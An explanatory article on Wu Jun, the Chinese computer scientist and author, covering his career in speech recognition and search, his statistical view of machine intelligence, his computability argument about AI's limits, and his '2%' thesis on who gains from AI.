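# Wu Jun (吴军) on artificial intelligence: its limits, its hype and its economic effects

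## Who is Wu Jun, and how did a search engineer become an explainer of AI?

Wu Jun (吴军) is a computer scientist, investor and author who worked on search at Google and at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Since 2006 he has explained computing to a large Chinese readership, first on a company blog, then in books and a paid audio column. Artificial intelligence is now one of his main subjects. Much of what he says about it builds on his training in speech recognition, among researchers who got machines to handle language by counting words in large bodies of text instead of teaching them grammar.

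Most of the dates in Wu's career come from biographies from sources with close ties to him. The fullest is *Jun Wu*, an undated page from SVIEF, a Silicon Valley entrepreneurship forum he chaired. His blog posts from the 2000s are better evidence for the events they also cover, because he wrote them closer to the time and on his employer's website.

### Speech recognition and Fred Jelinek

Wu earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. SVIEF gives no years for the degrees, but two prizes help to date them. Fan's (范) *数学之美*, a reading note from Sichuan University's library, lists best-paper awards at a Chinese national conference on speech interfaces in 1995 and at Eurospeech, the European speech conference, in 2000.

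Johns Hopkins mattered because Fred Jelinek was there. Jelinek had led the group at IBM that turned speech recognition into a branch of statistics, and Wu devoted a blog post to him, *数学之美 系列八* (吴, 2006). Before Jelinek, Wu writes, researchers treated speech recognition as a problem of artificial intelligence and pattern matching. Jelinek came to it from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and his group treated speech as a communication problem. He had met the field's founder, Claude Shannon, as a student at MIT. In 1972 he went to IBM's Watson laboratory on sabbatical, ended up running its speech group, and two years later chose to stay.

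The idea goes like this. A speaker has a sentence *w* in mind. The mouth and the air turn it into a sound signal *a*, and the recogniser has to work back from *a* to *w*, much as a receiver decodes a message from a noisy line. It picks the sentence for which

P(*a* | *w*) × P(*w*)

is largest. The first factor comes from the acoustic model and is the chance that someone saying *w* would produce this sound. The second comes from the language model, which gives the chance that anyone would say *w* in the first place. "Their house is cold" and "there house is cold" sound the same, so the acoustic model cannot separate them. The language model can, because the second hardly ever turns up in text. Engineers estimate both factors from recordings and documents, and nobody has to write down a rule of English grammar. In Wu's judgment this framework is what first made practical speech recognition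 possible.

It also made linguists look dispensable. Wu repeats Jelinek's famous quip that every time he fired a linguist, his system's error rate fell by a percentage point. Wu says the grudge began at Cornell, where a linguist promised to work with Jelinek on applying information theory to language but left to write operas, and that it grew at IBM, where Jelinek found linguists good at talking but poor at delivering. Wu clearly enjoys the remark, though he calls it slightly prejudiced.

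Jelinek left IBM in the early 1990s and built a speech and language laboratory at Johns Hopkins, known as CLSP, where 20 to 30 leading scientists and students came to work each summer. He failed many of his students and kept the rest for years, but he paid their way and found them internships, and his graduates went on to the laboratories of IBM, Microsoft, AT&T and Google. Wu says he either saw these things himself or heard them from Jelinek, including the raw carrots and celery at Jelinek's parties. His portrait is affectionate, and a linguist would tell the story differently, but it shows that he came away believing that a machine can do well at language without working the way a person does, and that the people who insisted otherwise had lost the argument.

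Wu described his own work in two posts from November 2006, one on the mathematics of his doctoral research and the next, *数学之美 系列十七 闪光的不一定是金子 谈谈搜索引擎作弊问题* (吴, 2006), on his first job at Google. His research was on maximum entropy models, which combine many kinds of evidence about the next word (the words before it, the topic, the grammar) while assuming nothing beyond what the data show. Every such model is an exponential function, and the work is in finding its parameters. Training starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely. The program then compares the model's prediction for each kind of evidence with the actual counts, lowers the parameter where the prediction is too high, raises it where the prediction is too low, and repeats until the parameters converge.

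The original version of this procedure was so slow and unstable that hardly anyone used it. The Della Pietra twins, in Jelinek's IBM group, made it ten to a hundred times faster. Wu then found a transformation that made it about a hundred times faster again for most models. He spent over an hour deriving it on a blackboard while his supervisor checked for errors. After two more days of thought, the supervisor agreed that it was right. Even with the faster method, one language model took 20 of the fastest Sun workstations three months.

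### Google, Tencent and venture capital

Wu joined Google in 2002, according to SVIEF. His first task was fighting web spam, pages that trick a search engine into ranking them too high. Spammers at first repeated keywords in tiny or invisible type, and later bought links from networks of empty sites. By Wu's account, Matt Cutts had spotted the problem at Google and started on it some months before Wu arrived, and Wu was one of several people who joined in. Within a few months they had removed about half of the spammers, and then spent a long time countering new tricks. Later biographies give Wu more credit. Margins' *吴军*, an author page on a book site, credits him and his colleagues with founding the field of search anti-spam.

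Wu explains his work on search spam by comparing it to cancelling noise on a phone call. If you call someone from a car with a loud engine, a phone that can learn the engine's frequency can add an opposite signal and cancel the noise. This works because engine noise repeats itself; purely random noise is very hard to remove. Wu says spam has a pattern too. Spammers cannot act at random, because their ranking would not rise, and they cannot invent a new trick every day. A search engine that collects data for a while can therefore find the pattern and subtract it. Readers with no training can follow this easily, and they learn a real principle of signal processing from it. Wu uses this kind of explanation in post after post.

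In 2003 he helped found Google's department for Chinese, Japanese and Korean search. SVIEF calls him the author of the algorithms, while Fan calls him their main designer, which is more plausible for a large company's product. From 2010 to 2012 he was a vice president at Tencent, in charge of search, search advertising, maps and infrastructure. SVIEF credits him with a sixfold rise in search traffic and revenue over those two years, though the figure deserves some caution given its source. He also became an adviser to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in 2012, according to Fan, and headed a national project to develop a new search engine and browser.

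He then returned to Google for two years to lead research on automatic question answering, the closest any of his jobs came to what chatbots do today. He left in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

He left to become an investor. According to SVIEF, he co-founded Amino Capital, a venture firm in Palo Alto, California, in 2014 and has since backed more than 90 American start-ups. Zonebourse's *Jun Wu*, an entry on a financial data site, also lists him as a founder, but it gives the founding date as 2012 and lists four other people as having set up the firm. Wu may have joined soon after it started and taken the title of founding partner. Either way, he has been a full-time investor for over a decade, and he stopped working as a researcher before large language models (the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT) existed.

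### From a company blog to the bookshops

Wu began writing as a sideline. In April 2006 Google's China blog began running his series "The Beauty of Mathematics" (数学之美), on the mathematics behind search, translation and speech recognition. The blog was an ordinary corporate one; that same month, *过犹不及* (Razavi, 2006) gave readers a company doctor's advice on keyboard posture. Wu's series had reached its eighth instalment by June and its seventeenth by late November.

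Wu began a second series, "On Top of Tides" (浪潮之巅), in July 2007. The blog's editor, who knew him as a scientist, was surprised that he had views on business. The series tells the history of technology companies as a succession of waves that carry a few lucky firms along. The first instalment, *浪潮之巅第一章* (吴, 2007), is about AT&T, where Wu had been an intern about ten years earlier. He recalled that the mood in the laboratory then was like Google's in 2007. He also promised to cover venture capital firms and investment banks, seven years before he became a venture capitalist. The twelfth chapter began in November 2008 with *浪潮之巅 第十二章 信息产业的规律性 (一)* (吴, 2008).

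Wu's interest in money was already clear in his 2006 post on maximum entropy, which ends with the Della Pietra twins working on Wall Street at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Wu estimated that a dollar invested there at the start in 1988 had grown to 200.

Both series became books. The English publisher dates the Chinese edition of 《数学之美》 to 2011, and Fan, writing about a 2014 edition, says that Wu rewrote almost every post so that non-specialists could follow. Wu later wrote many other books, including ones on universities (《大学之路》), the history of civilisation (《文明之光》) and Silicon Valley (《硅谷之谜》), as well as books of general advice such as 《见识》 and 《态度》. The two most relevant to AI are 《智能时代》 ("The Intelligence Era", 2016), on what data and machine intelligence will do to industry and work, and 《计算之魂》 ("The Soul of Computing"), on the ideas underlying computer science. Margins lists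 several national prizes for his books, including the Wenjin Prize.

The publisher of Wu's *The Beauty of Mathematics in Computer Science*, the English edition of 《数学之美》, reports that the Chinese original sold more than 600,000 copies and that the blog has more than two million followers. Fan reports more than a million clicks for the blog series. Followers and clicks are different measures, and neither number is audited, but an audience in the high hundreds of thousands seems a safe estimate, which is large for a book with chapters on hidden Markov models and matrix decomposition.

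The English edition's table of contents also gives a fair idea of what AI meant to Wu when he made his name. Only one of its 29 chapters, chapter 28, is about artificial neural networks, while all of chapter 7 is about Jelinek.

Dieter Riebesehl, who reviewed the English edition for the mathematical reviewing service zbMath, thought it might be quite valuable to readers curious about how much mathematics lies behind everyday services. The publisher chose that extract for its own sales page, so it is weak evidence of the book's quality. The blog posts contain slips. The opening of "On Top of Tides" lists the telephone among the inventions of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, a few lines after dating AT&T to 1877 and Bell Labs to 1925. Such errors do little harm to the argument, but Wu covers many subjects quickly, and he is more reliable on speech and search, where he did the work, than on the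 history of other subjects.

### Letters from Silicon Valley

The phone app Dedao (得到, "to get it", also known in English as iGet) gave writers a new way to reach readers when it opened in May 2016. The talk-show host Luo Zhenyu founded the app, which sells audio courses and columns. Vinogrodskaya (Виногродская, 2023), in *«Приложения платных знаний» и единство интеллектуального пространства в китайском интернете*, a study of such apps, connects their rise to the dominance of the mobile phone in Chinese internet use and to the media presence of Chinese scholars.

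A subscriber pays for one course at a time, usually 199 yuan (about $30) for a year, and listens to short pieces on the way to work. Wu's column, 《硅谷来信》 ("Letters from Silicon Valley"), is written as a series of letters to his subscribers. By December 2017 the app had 12.86 million users and 31 columnists, according to RADII's *"Paid Knowledge" App iGet Shows Another Side of the Chinese Internet* (2017), which lists Wu among the impressive names. A little later, the Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) reported 16 million users and 2.45 million subscriptions sold. At the standard price, those subscriptions would be worth nearly 490 million yuan.

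Wu's share of this is not public. Typical courses had tens of thousands of subscribers, and the most popular, by an economics professor, had over 200,000. Xing (2017), in *The price of knowledge*, reports that a column on start-ups by the head of a smartphone company had more than 30,000. A column of that size brings in about 6 million yuan a year before Dedao's cut.

Sixth Tone's *Why Money Can't Buy You Knowledge* accuses the paid-knowledge platforms of charging anxious middle-class customers for "formulaic answers to life's most complex questions". According to 环球网, Luo says he is lowering the cost of getting serious knowledge to people, not restricting access to something free and charging for it. Both could be right about different courses. Wu sells advice on both search and how to live, but his letters are worth more on search because he has built a search engine.

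Wu has two business interests that are relevant to his views on AI. He owns stakes in dozens of technology companies, which do better if the public thinks the technology is real and not too dangerous. He also sells courses and books and sits on the board of CITIC Press, a large Chinese publisher, and that business does better if people feel they have to keep up. Neither interest makes him wrong, but his advice roughly aligns with both.

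Wu is still much in demand as a speaker. On 11 July 2026 he spoke to about 300 people at the Hainan provincial library on the opportunities and challenges of AI for the island's free-trade port. The mobile operator China Mobile ran the event with a branch of the state news agency Xinhua, under the guidance of the provincial Party propaganda department. China Mobile also set up a display of its products, with a robot dog for the children. *中国移动全球通大讲堂海南开讲 《浪潮之巅》作者吴军解码人工智能时代发展之机*, the report by 新华网 (Xinhuanet, 2026), is favourable, as one would expect from one of the hosts. Wu answered questions on using the technology, training people and platforms for trading data, according to the report, which hardly quotes him.

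The opinions in 新华网's report on the talk come from the audience. Zhang Tao, who had recently settled on the island, said that Wu had explained the limits of large models thoroughly and that the talk had given him more confidence about working there. Qiao Jie came wondering whether AI will replace people, and left thinking it was better to ask how to use it to improve oneself. 新华网 described Wu as a Silicon Valley computer scientist and best-selling author, and did not mention that he invests in technology companies.

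## What does Wu Jun think machine intelligence is, and what can it not do?

Wu uses "machine intelligence" (机器智能) to mean machines that solve problems with data and computation, without imitating human thought. The idea appears in the first "Beauty of Mathematics" post, of 3 April 2006, which explains how a computer can tell a sensible sentence from nonsense by counting words. His later writing about Go builds on this idea.

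### The statistical language model

The post is about the statistical language model, the part of Jelinek's speech recogniser that judges how likely a sentence is. Take a sentence S made up of the words w1, w2, and so on up to wn. The chain rule of probability breaks it into one factor per word:

P(S) = P(w1) P(w2|w1) … P(wn|w1 … wn-1)

Here P(w2|w1) is the chance that the second word is w2, given that the first was w1. Each later factor takes into account every earlier word. The formula is exact, but nobody can fill in the numbers because there are too many possible word sequences. According to Yuret (2006), in *using google as language model*, English has about 100,000 different words, which makes 10 billion possible pairs and 10^15 possible triples. By the same arithmetic, there are 10^25 possible sequences of five words, and most of the sensible ones will never appear in any collection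 of text.

Wu gets around this with the Markov assumption, the simplification that the next word depends only on the word just before it (or, in a slightly more complex model, on the last few). The formula shrinks to

P(S) = P(w1) P(w2|w1) P(w3|w2) … P(wn|wn-1)

and each factor is now easy to estimate. Count how often the pair occurs in the text, then divide by how often its first word occurs:

P(wi|wi-1) = count(wi-1, wi) / count(wi-1)

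The assumption is plainly false as a description of language. In "the keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing", the verb is "are" because of "keys", seven words earlier, but a model of word pairs predicts the verb from "hall" alone. Wu defends the model by arguing that it works anyway.

His example in the next post is word segmentation. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to find the words before it can count them. The obvious method is to scan from left to right and take the longest dictionary word each time. Wu shows that this fails on 发展中国家, "developing country". The correct split is 发展 / 中 / 国家 (develop / in the midst of / country), but the scan takes 中国 as a word and produces 发展 / 中国 / 家, roughly "develop / China / home". A refinement from the 1980s chooses the split with the fewest words, which doesn't help here because both splits have three.

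A language model picks the split with the higher probability. Wu gives no counts, so the ones below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Pair | Times the pair occurs | Times its first word occurs | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 发展, then 中 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 中, then 国家 | 400 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 发展, then 中国 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 中国, then 家 | 8 | 40,000 | 0.0002 |

Both splits begin with 发展, so that word's probability cancels out. The correct split scores 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 and the wrong one scores 0.01 × 0.0002 = 0.000002. The correct split is therefore 500 times more likely, and the program can calculate this without any concept of a country.

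One remaining practical difficulty is the number of ways to divide a sentence into words. A sentence of 30 characters has 29 gaps, each of which may or may not be a word boundary, so there are more than 500 million ways to divide it. Wu's answer is dynamic programming, in which the program works along the sentence and keeps only the best way to divide the text up to each point, instead of trying every combination. Another difficulty is that a pair of words that never occurs in the text has an estimated probability of zero, so any sentence containing it also gets a probability of zero, however natural it is. Engineers fix this by smoothing, which moves a little probability from pairs that occur in the text to pairs that don't. The English edition of Wu's book covers smoothing in its chapter on language models.

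### Rules against statistics

Wu presents the history of the field as a contest that the grammar-based approach lost. He writes that decades of work on grammar rules brought almost no breakthroughs in language processing by computer. The approach had seemed natural because pupils learn language by studying grammar and analysing sentences, and Noam Chomsky's theory of formal languages strengthened the belief that machines should do the same. Wu calls Chomsky the greatest linguist in history in the same passage that describes the lack of breakthroughs.

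Wu contrasts that record with several successes of statistical models. In the 1970s Jelinek's group at IBM and, independently, Jim and Janet Baker at Carnegie Mellon brought these models to speech recognition. According to Wu, the error rate fell to 10%, from 30% with earlier methods based on artificial intelligence and pattern matching. Around 1990 Guo Jin of Tsinghua University used a language model to cut errors in Chinese word segmentation by a factor of ten. Kai-Fu Lee, who was running Google's China business when Wu wrote, had used one to make a recognition task with 997 words only as hard as choosing among 20.

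Wu reports that Google's statistical system was the best in the world in the 2005 machine translation evaluation run by NIST, the American standards institute, and scored far above every rule-based system. He was writing on Google's own blog, and the lead over rule-based systems was probably smaller than the scores suggest. NIST's automatic score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a machine's output shares with human translations. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that BLEU can underrate rule-based systems compared with human judges. Google itself used a rule-based system from the company Systran for most language pairs until 2007. Wu was still right about the direction of the field, which statistical systems and later neural networks took over.

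Chomsky objected in principle to statistical models of language. In 1957 he pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had both presumably never occurred in English. A model built on counts should therefore find them equally unlikely, although any speaker can hear that only the first is grammatical. This is a strong objection to models that use raw counts, but a much weaker one to models that can generalise. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira used newspaper text to train a model that grouped words into classes based on the words that appear near them. It made the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable. Linguists have a better objection, that a model trained on far more text than any child hears does not explain how children learn to talk. Wu does not try to explain that in his posts, where his aim was a recogniser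 that worked.

Wu argues that a machine can turn a problem of intelligence into a problem of data, and need not think as people do to solve it. In the third post he shows that Jelinek's calculation for speech also works for translation and spelling correction, with a foreign sentence or a misspelt one in place of the sound. The language model stays the same, and only the other factor changes.

This view is no longer unusual in China. Li Guojie (2025), in *人工智能到底是一门什么学问？*, an essay on what kind of discipline AI is, also treats AI as a method for solving complex problems and not merely a simulation of people. Large language models fit the claim too. They keep the chain rule but drop the Markov assumption, and a neural network trained on text estimates the next piece of text from thousands of earlier ones. In a live talk, summarised in English in dbaplus Community's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New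 Revolution*, Wu traced ChatGPT to the 1972 language model of Jelinek's team. That lineage is fair, but a table of word pairs cannot write an essay, and much of what changed between the two models was the handling of long contexts, which Wu's formula left out.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In *阿法狗围棋系统的简要分析*, a technical analysis of the program, Tian Yuandong (2016) noted that many people had expected computers to need another 10 to 30 years to catch up with the top professionals.

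Wu's 《智能时代》 appeared a few months later and used the match as a leading example. He explains that Google trained the program on hundreds of thousands of games between strong players, then had versions of it play each other millions of times. This produced a mathematical model that estimates the probability of winning from any position, with no hand-written rules of good play. A search procedure then concentrates computing time on the most promising moves. Wu concludes that Go looks like a problem of intelligence but is fundamentally one of data and algorithms. He accepts the victory in full, but in his view it did not show that a machine had learned to reason about Go as Lee Sedol does.

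In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese teenager then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Kai-Fu Lee called that match China's "Sputnik moment", the shock that set off the government's rush into AI. Wu's explanation of the first match also applies to this one. But a few months later DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of the game, learned entirely by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

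That result weakens the part of Wu's account that rests on human records, because the hundreds of thousands of expert games turned out to be unnecessary. One can still call Go a problem of data, but only if "data" includes games the machine generates itself, and most of the work is then computation. If machine intelligence were only a digest of what people have already done, one might expect it to level off near the best human performance, but in Go it went well past that.

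### The argument from computability

Wu also argues that some limits will remain however much data and speed machines have. His argument rests on computability, the question of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve at all. He makes this argument in 《计算之魂》 and in his columns, and the third Chinese edition of 《数学之美》 has a chapter on it.

Wu argues that computers can deal with only some of the problems people have, and he rules out three kinds. Some problems have no mathematical form. For instance, nobody knows how to turn the question of whether to forgive a friend into a calculation. Others can be stated exactly in mathematics but have no algorithm, meaning no procedure that is sure to give the right answer in every case. The third kind have an algorithm, but it is too slow to be useful. A computer could find the shortest route for a delivery driver with 25 stops by comparing every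 possible order, but at a billion orders a second this would take almost 500 million years.

The surprising claim that some mathematical problems have no algorithm goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who in 1928 asked for a procedure that could decide the truth of any mathematical statement. According to *AI歷史的重要里程碑* (2026), a Chinese history of AI's milestones, Alan Turing answered him in a paper submitted to the London Mathematical Society on 28 May 1936. The paper gave the first convincing definition of a mechanical procedure, using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, and showed that no such machine could do what Hilbert wanted.

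The best-known version of the result is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose someone has written a checker that can take any program and its input and always predict correctly which will happen. They could then easily write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict what that program would do when given its own text, and does the opposite. When this second program is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

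Problems without such a trick built in can be just as impossible to solve. The chapter in 《数学之美》 uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether an equation such as x² + y² = z² has a solution in whole numbers. That equation has many solutions, while 2x − 2y = 1 has none because the left side is always even. Individual equations can be easy to decide, but in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no method works for all of them. An article by Jie Wang, summarised on the Australian air force website Runway, gives the further example of the domino problem, which is to decide whether copies of a given set of tiles with coloured edges can cover an endless floor with all the colours matching.

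Turing's proof is about an imaginary machine, and applying it to a data centre takes a further step. Mathematicians have proposed several different definitions of computation and proved them equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis extends this equivalence to every mechanism anyone could build. As a 2023 article in the Chinese journal 数学文化 explains, that extension is a working consensus and not a theorem, since nobody can prove anything about devices that nobody has thought of yet. Still, no known computer is an exception, and a neural network running on ordinary chips certainly isn't, so Wu is well justified in saying that these limits apply to AI.

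### Does the argument keep machines below people?

These mathematical limits would separate human intelligence from machine intelligence only if people could get past them, and the theorems do not show that people can. Mathematicians also have no method that settles every equation in Hilbert's tenth problem. Turing addressed this objection to machine intelligence in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, noting that people assert without proof that the human mind is free of such limits.

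Wu's argument then depends on whether human thinking is itself a kind of computation. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, treats AI as the study of whether, and how far, cognition is computable. If it is, Turing's limits apply to people as well as machines. If it is not, someone has to show what people can do that no program could, as the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have tried to do. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so must be more than a set of rules. But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about rules rich enough to describe a human mind. Most logicians reject their argument, and Wu's three steps include no other argument that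 people can do something no program could.

The theorems also show only that no single method works for every case. They don't rule out a program that correctly answers a particular yes-or-no question, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. It is hard to find out which one is correct, and people and machines both do that by looking for a proof.

Slow algorithms also limit machines less than they seem to. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for any computer to examine, but AlphaGo won after examining only a tiny fraction of them, because it only had to play better than its opponent. The delivery driver likewise needs only a good route, and good software finds an excellent one for 25 stops almost at once, usually the best one.

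The remaining group, problems with no mathematical form, is the most appealing part of Wu's case, but his own early work suggests that the group is not fixed. Nobody has ever defined a good translation in mathematical terms. Jelinek's followers calculated which sentence was most probable instead, and the answers were useful. Large language models do something similar when people ask for advice or consolation. Their answers may be bad, but engineers built a machine that gives them without having a formula for good ones.

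### Two proofs and an exam

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture and that nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the proof.

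The other case, the Unique Games Conjecture, is closer to Wu's subject. It concerns puzzles in which one colours the points of a network, and the colour at one end of each link dictates the colour at the other. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where almost every link can be satisfied from puzzles where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof, which comes with a version that a computer can check line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

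Wu could reply that both problems had an exact mathematical form, so they were always among those he leaves to computers. That is true, but those problems include work that the best human specialists had tried and failed to do, so his argument offers little comfort to anyone hoping to stay ahead of the machines. The machine's Unique Games proof also supports his point about slow algorithms. It shows that for many practical problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard, which is one of the stronger known limits on what machines and people can calculate quickly.

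The better evidence for Wu's side comes from questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 such questions, which were developed starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of the same question. Almost three quarters of the errors came from misreading images, where letting the model reason for longer helped much less than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that standard tests record the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

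The exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions because it started from known failures. Even so, people rarely get such a question right and then miss it after a small change in wording. This difference between people and models supports Wu's view, held since 2006, that these machines reach their answers by a different route from ours. It doesn't support the argument from computability, because most of the errors are in reading pictures, a skill that has been improving for years and that no theorem shows to be impossible for computers.

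## Who does Wu Jun think will gain and lose in the "intelligence era"?

Wu's view of who profits from new technology predates his writing on AI and comes from 《浪潮之巅》 ("On Top of Tides"). In its opening chapter, Wu writes that for more than a century a few companies have been, by design or by accident, on the crest of a technological revolution. Such a company can drift forward for ten years or more even if it does nothing, until the next wave comes. His examples run from AT&T and IBM to Yahoo and Google. One wave is enough for a person, though it won't keep a company on top permanently, and Wu thinks catching a big one is the best luck a young person can have.

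### AT&T and the people it carried

AT&T grew slowly, taking 15 years to extend its service from New York to Chicago and 38 to cover the whole United States. In 1892 a call to Chicago cost $2 a minute, which Wu converts to about $100 in 2007 money. The company's monopoly profits paid for Bell Labs, and Wu dwells on how this benefited the staff. The best could win a Nobel Prize, and ordinary engineers had good pay, a reliable pension and the respect of their neighbours.

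Wu attributes AT&T's decline to its decision to split itself into three in 1995, which he blames on greed, and to the new outside competition that followed. Most people date the decline to 1984, when an antitrust case forced AT&T to hand its local telephone business to seven regional companies. But AT&T kept most of the long-distance market and sold the regional companies nearly all their equipment, and by 1994 its revenue was close to $70 billion. About ten years after the split, SBC, one of the regional companies, bought what remained of AT&T, and the French firm Alcatel took over Lucent, which had inherited the Bell Labs name.

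A company can sometimes move from one wave of technology to another. Wu's chapter on IBM describes a quarrel after the Second World War between Thomas Watson senior, who thought electronics unreliable, and his son, who wanted to replace mechanical tabulating machines with electronics. The son won and became president in 1952. Wu attributes IBM's long life to conservatism, which made it miss many opportunities but kept it focused on what mattered most. He also applied the idea of waves to places, arguing in 2009 that the areas around New York and Boston faded as technology centres when their big firms did, while Silicon Valley lasted because Asia was growing and Stanford kept supplying new technology.

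The thesis is hard to test because Wu picks his companies after they have won, and he could have told an equally good story about a cautious company that missed the next wave. It also leaves out most of the people a wave affects. AT&T's customers, for example, did very well in the end, since by 2007 an American could phone abroad for ten cents a minute or less.

When AT&T replaced American telephone operators with dial equipment, mostly between 1920 and 1940, the loss fell mainly on the women who already worked as operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities before and after the change. Ten years after it, women who had been operators were less likely to have a job, and those who did often had a lower-paid one. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as those before it, many of them as typists and secretaries.

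### "Existing industry plus new technology"

《智能时代》 ("The Intelligence Era") treats data and machine intelligence as the next wave of technology. Its main formula is that an existing industry plus a new technology makes a new industry. Steam and electricity transformed existing industries, and Wu expects machine intelligence to do the same to farming, medicine, law and journalism. Business owners therefore need to adopt the technology before their competitors do, but they don't need to invent anything.

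The publisher of the Taiwanese edition, 《超級智能時代》 ("The Super-Intelligent Era", 2016), presented the book's cases as equations in its sales copy: agriculture plus AI equals drip irrigation, sport plus AI equals the Golden State Warriors, and manufacturing plus AI equals Tesla. The copy is not factually reliable. For instance, the publisher claims that Tesla has never hired production-line workers, but thousands of them were building cars at its California factory that year.

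Drip irrigation delivers water drop by drop to the roots of each plant through a pipe with small outlets, so little evaporates. Israeli engineers made the method practical for modern farming in the 1950s and 60s, according to the blog of the investment firm OurCrowd. This took advances in plastics and water pressure, and no data. Computer control came later, with a sensor that measures soil moisture and a controller that opens the valve when the reading falls below a target. It uses data, but only as simply as a thermostat does. Machine learning reached the fields about half a century after the pipes, with companies such as Prospera, whose software analyses pictures from cameras among the crops. The case fits Wu's formula well if the new technology is the pipe rather than computer control or machine learning.

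The Warriors are a better example of what data can do. In 2010 a group led by the venture capitalist Joe Lacob bought the basketball team, then one of the weaker ones in the league. In Wu's account, the new owners studied the statistics of past games and built the team's attack around quick passing and long-range shots. A shot from behind the three-point line goes in about 35% of the time, so it is worth 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 points on average. A long shot from just inside the line goes in about 40% of the time but scores only two points, so it is worth 0.80. Teams had been taking thousands of these long two-point shots every year. In the 2015–16 season the Warriors won a record 73 of their 82 games.

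The arena did have some AI, in camera systems that tracked the ball and every player 25 times a second. But the decision to shoot from further out required only multiplication and a player who could make the shots. The Taiwanese publisher credits data with producing the star shooter Stephen Curry, but the team had signed him in 2009, before Lacob arrived. Other teams could read the same statistics, and the average team went from 24 three-point shots a game in 2015–16 to almost 38 nine years later. Early adopters keep this kind of advantage only until others copy them, which matters for Wu's best-known prediction.

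### The 2% claim

Near the end of 《智能时代》, Wu urges readers to strive to be among the 2% (争当2%的人). He argues that in every technological revolution a person, a company or even a country can either join the wave and be in the top 2% or hesitate and be left behind. The 2% include the engineers who build intelligent machines and anyone who uses the machines to rebuild an older trade, as Lacob did with basketball. The other 98% lose their place as machines take over their work, and the new industries need far fewer people than the old ones let go. Wu thinks society needs about half a century to absorb such a shock, so a person could spend a whole career waiting for the benefits.

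His publisher in Taiwan made this harsher. In the subtitle there, the top 2% will control the world and the remaining 98% will be eliminated (淘汰). In the milder mainland subtitle, big data and the intelligence revolution will redefine the future. Wu uses the number and the word for elimination himself, but the publisher added the part about controlling the world to the title. According to the sales copy, joining the 2% is simple because one only has to embrace the revolution. But it can't be simple for everyone, because even if all readers follow the advice, 98% of them will still be outside the top 2%.

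Wu offers no data for the figure. He applies it equally to people, companies and countries, and 2% of the world's countries would be about four. The nearest thing to a source in his earlier work is a 2008 blog chapter, where he reports that only 2% to 3% of start-ups succeeded even in 2000, at the height of the internet boom. He counted a start-up as a success if it went public or was bought. He added that share prices rose for only 2% to 3% of those that went public. Wu doesn't connect these numbers with the later claim, and the failure rate of start-ups is weak evidence about the prospects of nurses or accountants.

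That chapter also gives almost the opposite advice. Wu describes discouraging young people who wanted to found companies, and he lists luck last among the things a founder needs but calls it the most important. Some years later, in a graduation speech at Johns Hopkins, he passed on a lesson from the university's former president that good luck often leads to bad results and bad luck to good ones. If Wu believes this, he should be wary of telling readers that the right attitude will put them in the top 2%.

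The half-century figure has much better support. In *Engels' Pause*, Robert Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gain in that period went to the owners of capital. Over the next 60 years, wages grew faster than output. According to VanderMey's (2016) *60-Second Book Review*, Ryan Avent's *The Wealth of Humans* also stresses how long the industrial revolution took to remake the world economy, and says the adjustment required, among other things, a world war and the invention of welfare.

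The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson would object to treating the delay as a fixed feature of technology. Their history *Power and Progress*, the subject of Zhang's *Book Review* (2025), finds that technology has brought uneven gains from medieval farming onwards. They argue that ordinary people shared in the gains when they had the power to insist on it, through unions, votes and laws. Wu says much more about how individuals can get ahead of the 98% than about what the 98% could do together.

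### What has happened to workers so far

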